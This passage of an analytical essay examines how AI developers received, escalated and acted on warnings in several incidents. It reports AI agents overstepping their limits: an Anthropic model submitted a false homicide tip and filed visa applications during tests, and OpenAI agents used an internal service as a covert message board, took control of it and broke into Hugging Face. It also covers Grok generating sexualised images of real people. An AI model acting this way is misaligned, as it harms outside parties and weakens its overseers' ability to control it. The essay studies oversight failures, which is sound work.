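The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal then revealed the earlier debate among OpenAI's staff. By 26 February, OpenAI was saying it had changed its rules and would now send such messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter, Fortune (2026) reported. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary,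 and yet grossly insufficient".

OpenAI had enough people to read the posts. It might have decided differently if a specialist in assessing threats of violence had advised it, or if the employees who disagreed could have taken the case to someone outside the management line. A lower threshold for referring cases to the police requires more staff, because someone has to review each extra referral before it is sent.

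### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers requests on the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit photographs with Grok. Users began asking it to edit photographs to show women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results.

Journalists and staff had seen the danger earlier. In August 2025 The Verge reported that xAI's new video tool had produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift even though the user had not asked for nudity. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images. It also reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

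On 2 January 2026, Grok's account acknowledged lapses in its safeguards and promised an urgent fix. The chatbot may have written that post itself, so it is weak evidence of any decision by people at xAI. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received the reply "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, which puts the responsibility on users.

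On 9 January, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the UK's communications regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January, twelve days after the post about safeguards, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters could still get such images from Grok in early February.

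The Center for Countering Digital Hate, extrapolating from a sample, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 270,000 a day. Spending one minute on each would have taken moderators 4,500 hours of work a day, so no complaints team could have kept up. A larger safety team might have tested the editing feature properly before release. Once the images were spreading, the only useful response was to restrict the feature, and the people who could do that had apparently already heard the warnings.

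### Anthropic's police tip and visa applications

The three remaining incidents took place during tests, but they affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

In July 2026 Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect, and submitted the form at 11.27 pm on 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

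Models also filed 20 applications for US visas through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that officials had not processed any of the applications when Anthropic's reviewers found them. Anthropic told US officials about the applications in early October, more than four months after the first one.

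Nobody outside Anthropic could easily have warned the company that the model had sent a tip to the police. The police department's system marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on to detectives. A detective who read it would have had no reason to suspect that an AI model sent it, because the model left the name and contact fields empty. The only clear evidence was in Anthropic's own records of what the model did. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

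If someone had read the records of the first visa application within a month or two, Anthropic could have blocked the models from such sites before they filed the other 19 applications. The same is true of the police tip, which came before the August applications.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for more serious incidents, in which its models had broken into outside systems. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four known incidents. The company then used software to scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken about 490 people a full year. Software has to do the first sorting at this scale, and the staff who matter are those who decide what it should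 look for, because a search for break-ins may well miss a polite message in a web form.

After discovering the tip, Anthropic took about nine more days to tell the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the notification to 7 October, while Anthropic gives 8 October and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the total delay "unacceptable". Anthropic could have sent a first message much sooner, since the police needed to know only when the tip was submitted and that they should ignore it. The EU's rules on medical devices allow an incomplete first report so that it can be sent sooner.

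Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company found had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That explanation is plausible, and a spam filter prevented harm, but Anthropic could not have counted on the filter.

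Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring works. Anthropic has also built software that, in tests, blocked all the cases the company described. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for outside verification.

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

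Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but the company's own account leaves little doubt that it had several earlier chances to stop them. OpenAI published the dates in a technical report in August:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an internal software service as a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
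- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** After the agents' activity had knocked out the service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and began closing the gaps they knew about.
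- **7 July.** The cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **11–13 July.** The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** Another alert reached OpenAI's staff, who began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later.
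- **20 July.** OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face.
- **21 July.** OpenAI told the public.

Two groups at OpenAI had therefore seen the message board before July. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the incident as a security fault, fixed it and let the tests restart. If they had known that agents were cooperating across separate tests, they would have had a much stronger reason to keep the tests off.

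The 27 June decision, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made more widely known, was a different mistake. The alert worked and staff correctly identified its cause, but they let the test continue. The decision looks worse in hindsight than it was, because engineers running a hacking test expect behaviour that resembles hacking, and the agents had not yet reached Hugging Face. But pausing the test would have had little downside, and staff had 14 days to reconsider before the break-in.

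OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The company concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the June alert came two weeks before the break-in and did not stop the test.

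The planned procedural changes address that problem more directly. OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and how severe it must be, and plans to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is also working on software that would end a test automatically if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly.

### How these cases became public

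These six incidents are a skewed sample of the warnings that developers receive, because they are all ones that became public. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the debate about the Tumbler Ridge account, and Grok's images appeared on a public network. Anthropic published its own cases, but other companies may not have published theirs. Bot Mutiny mentions a test in May 2026 in which a Google model got into three companies' websites. Google said nothing in public until The Wall Street Journal approached it four months later.

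The six cases cannot show how often developers mishandle warnings, because those handled well rarely become news. Besides the account in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI may have referred others to the police in time, or correctly decided not to refer many more.

OpenAI's three appearances do not make it the worst at handling warnings. It has an enormous number of users, and it published more detail about the Hugging Face breach than any US rule required, as the technology newsletter Platformer points out. It also let three outside researchers study the incident, and they published a 91-page report. A company that had not disclosed the May sighting and the June alert would look better in this comparison.

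None of the six incidents came to light because an ordinary user filled in a developer's reporting form. Users wrote to Altman and complained about Grok, but the other early warnings came from testers, monitoring software and staff. A report like the methotrexate one, about one wrong answer to one patient, would probably never become public if the developer lost it. These cases are therefore better evidence of how staff pass warnings on and decide what to do about them than of how well companies review incoming reports.

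### Receiving, escalating and acting

| Case | Who first had the information | Who could decide | How long it took | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update | Users who wrote in March 2025, then testers | Those who approved the release | 3 days from release to first fix | Acting |
| Tumbler Ridge | Monitoring software, then about a dozen staff | OpenAI's managers | About 8 months until police heard, after the attack | Acting |
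| Grok images | Safety staff and journalists, in 2025 | Managers at X and xAI | 12 days from Grok's post to the wider block | Acting |
| Police tip | Nobody at Anthropic until it reviewed its records | Anthropic | 72 days to find it, about 9 more to tell police | Receiving |
| Visa applications | Nobody at Anthropic until it reviewed its records | Anthropic | More than 4 months from the first filing to notification | Receiving |
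| Hugging Face | An internal team, in late May | On-call staff, then incident leaders | About 8 weeks from the first sighting to the final halt | Escalating, then acting |

Extra staff would have helped most in the two cases in which a developer did not receive a warning, but only with software to narrow the search. If a monitoring program had flagged 50 instances a day in which a model submitted something to an outside website, two or three people could have read them all at ten minutes each. One of them would probably have questioned a visa application in May. Without such a program, even hundreds of extra reviewers would have found the application only by luck.

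In June and July, OpenAI lacked a link between teams. The people who saw the message board in May and the people who investigated the June alert each had some of the relevant information, but apparently no one was responsible for combining it before the tests resumed. One person responsible for every report of unexpected model behaviour, whether from a researcher or a security tool, could have done that without a bigger team. A shared log that the incident leaders had to read before approving a restart might have been enough.

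Clearer authority would also have helped the on-call staff on 27 June. They could investigate and advise, but OpenAI had not yet set out which model behaviour required them to stop a test. If the person on call may pause a test without asking anyone, like the incident commander in the methotrexate example, a mistaken pause delays research by a few days, whereas OpenAI's failure to pause its test led another company to lose control of part of its systems.

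Authority seems to have been clear in the three failures to act. OpenAI's managers had the power to refuse the April release and to call the Canadian police, but chose to do neither. X could restrict Grok's image editing at any time, as it eventually did. Giving the same people a clearer mandate would have changed nothing. A rule limiting their discretion might have changed the outcome, such as one that delays a release when experienced testers object, or one that lets a threat specialist refer a case to the police over a manager's objection.

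Under such rules, testers will sometimes delay a good release, and specialists will sometimes send the police to the wrong person. A developer can limit both errors by setting a short deadline for resolving each objection and by having someone review afterwards how often the objectors were right. In April 2025, a delay of a few days would have been long enough for someone to ask OpenAI's testers what exactly felt off.
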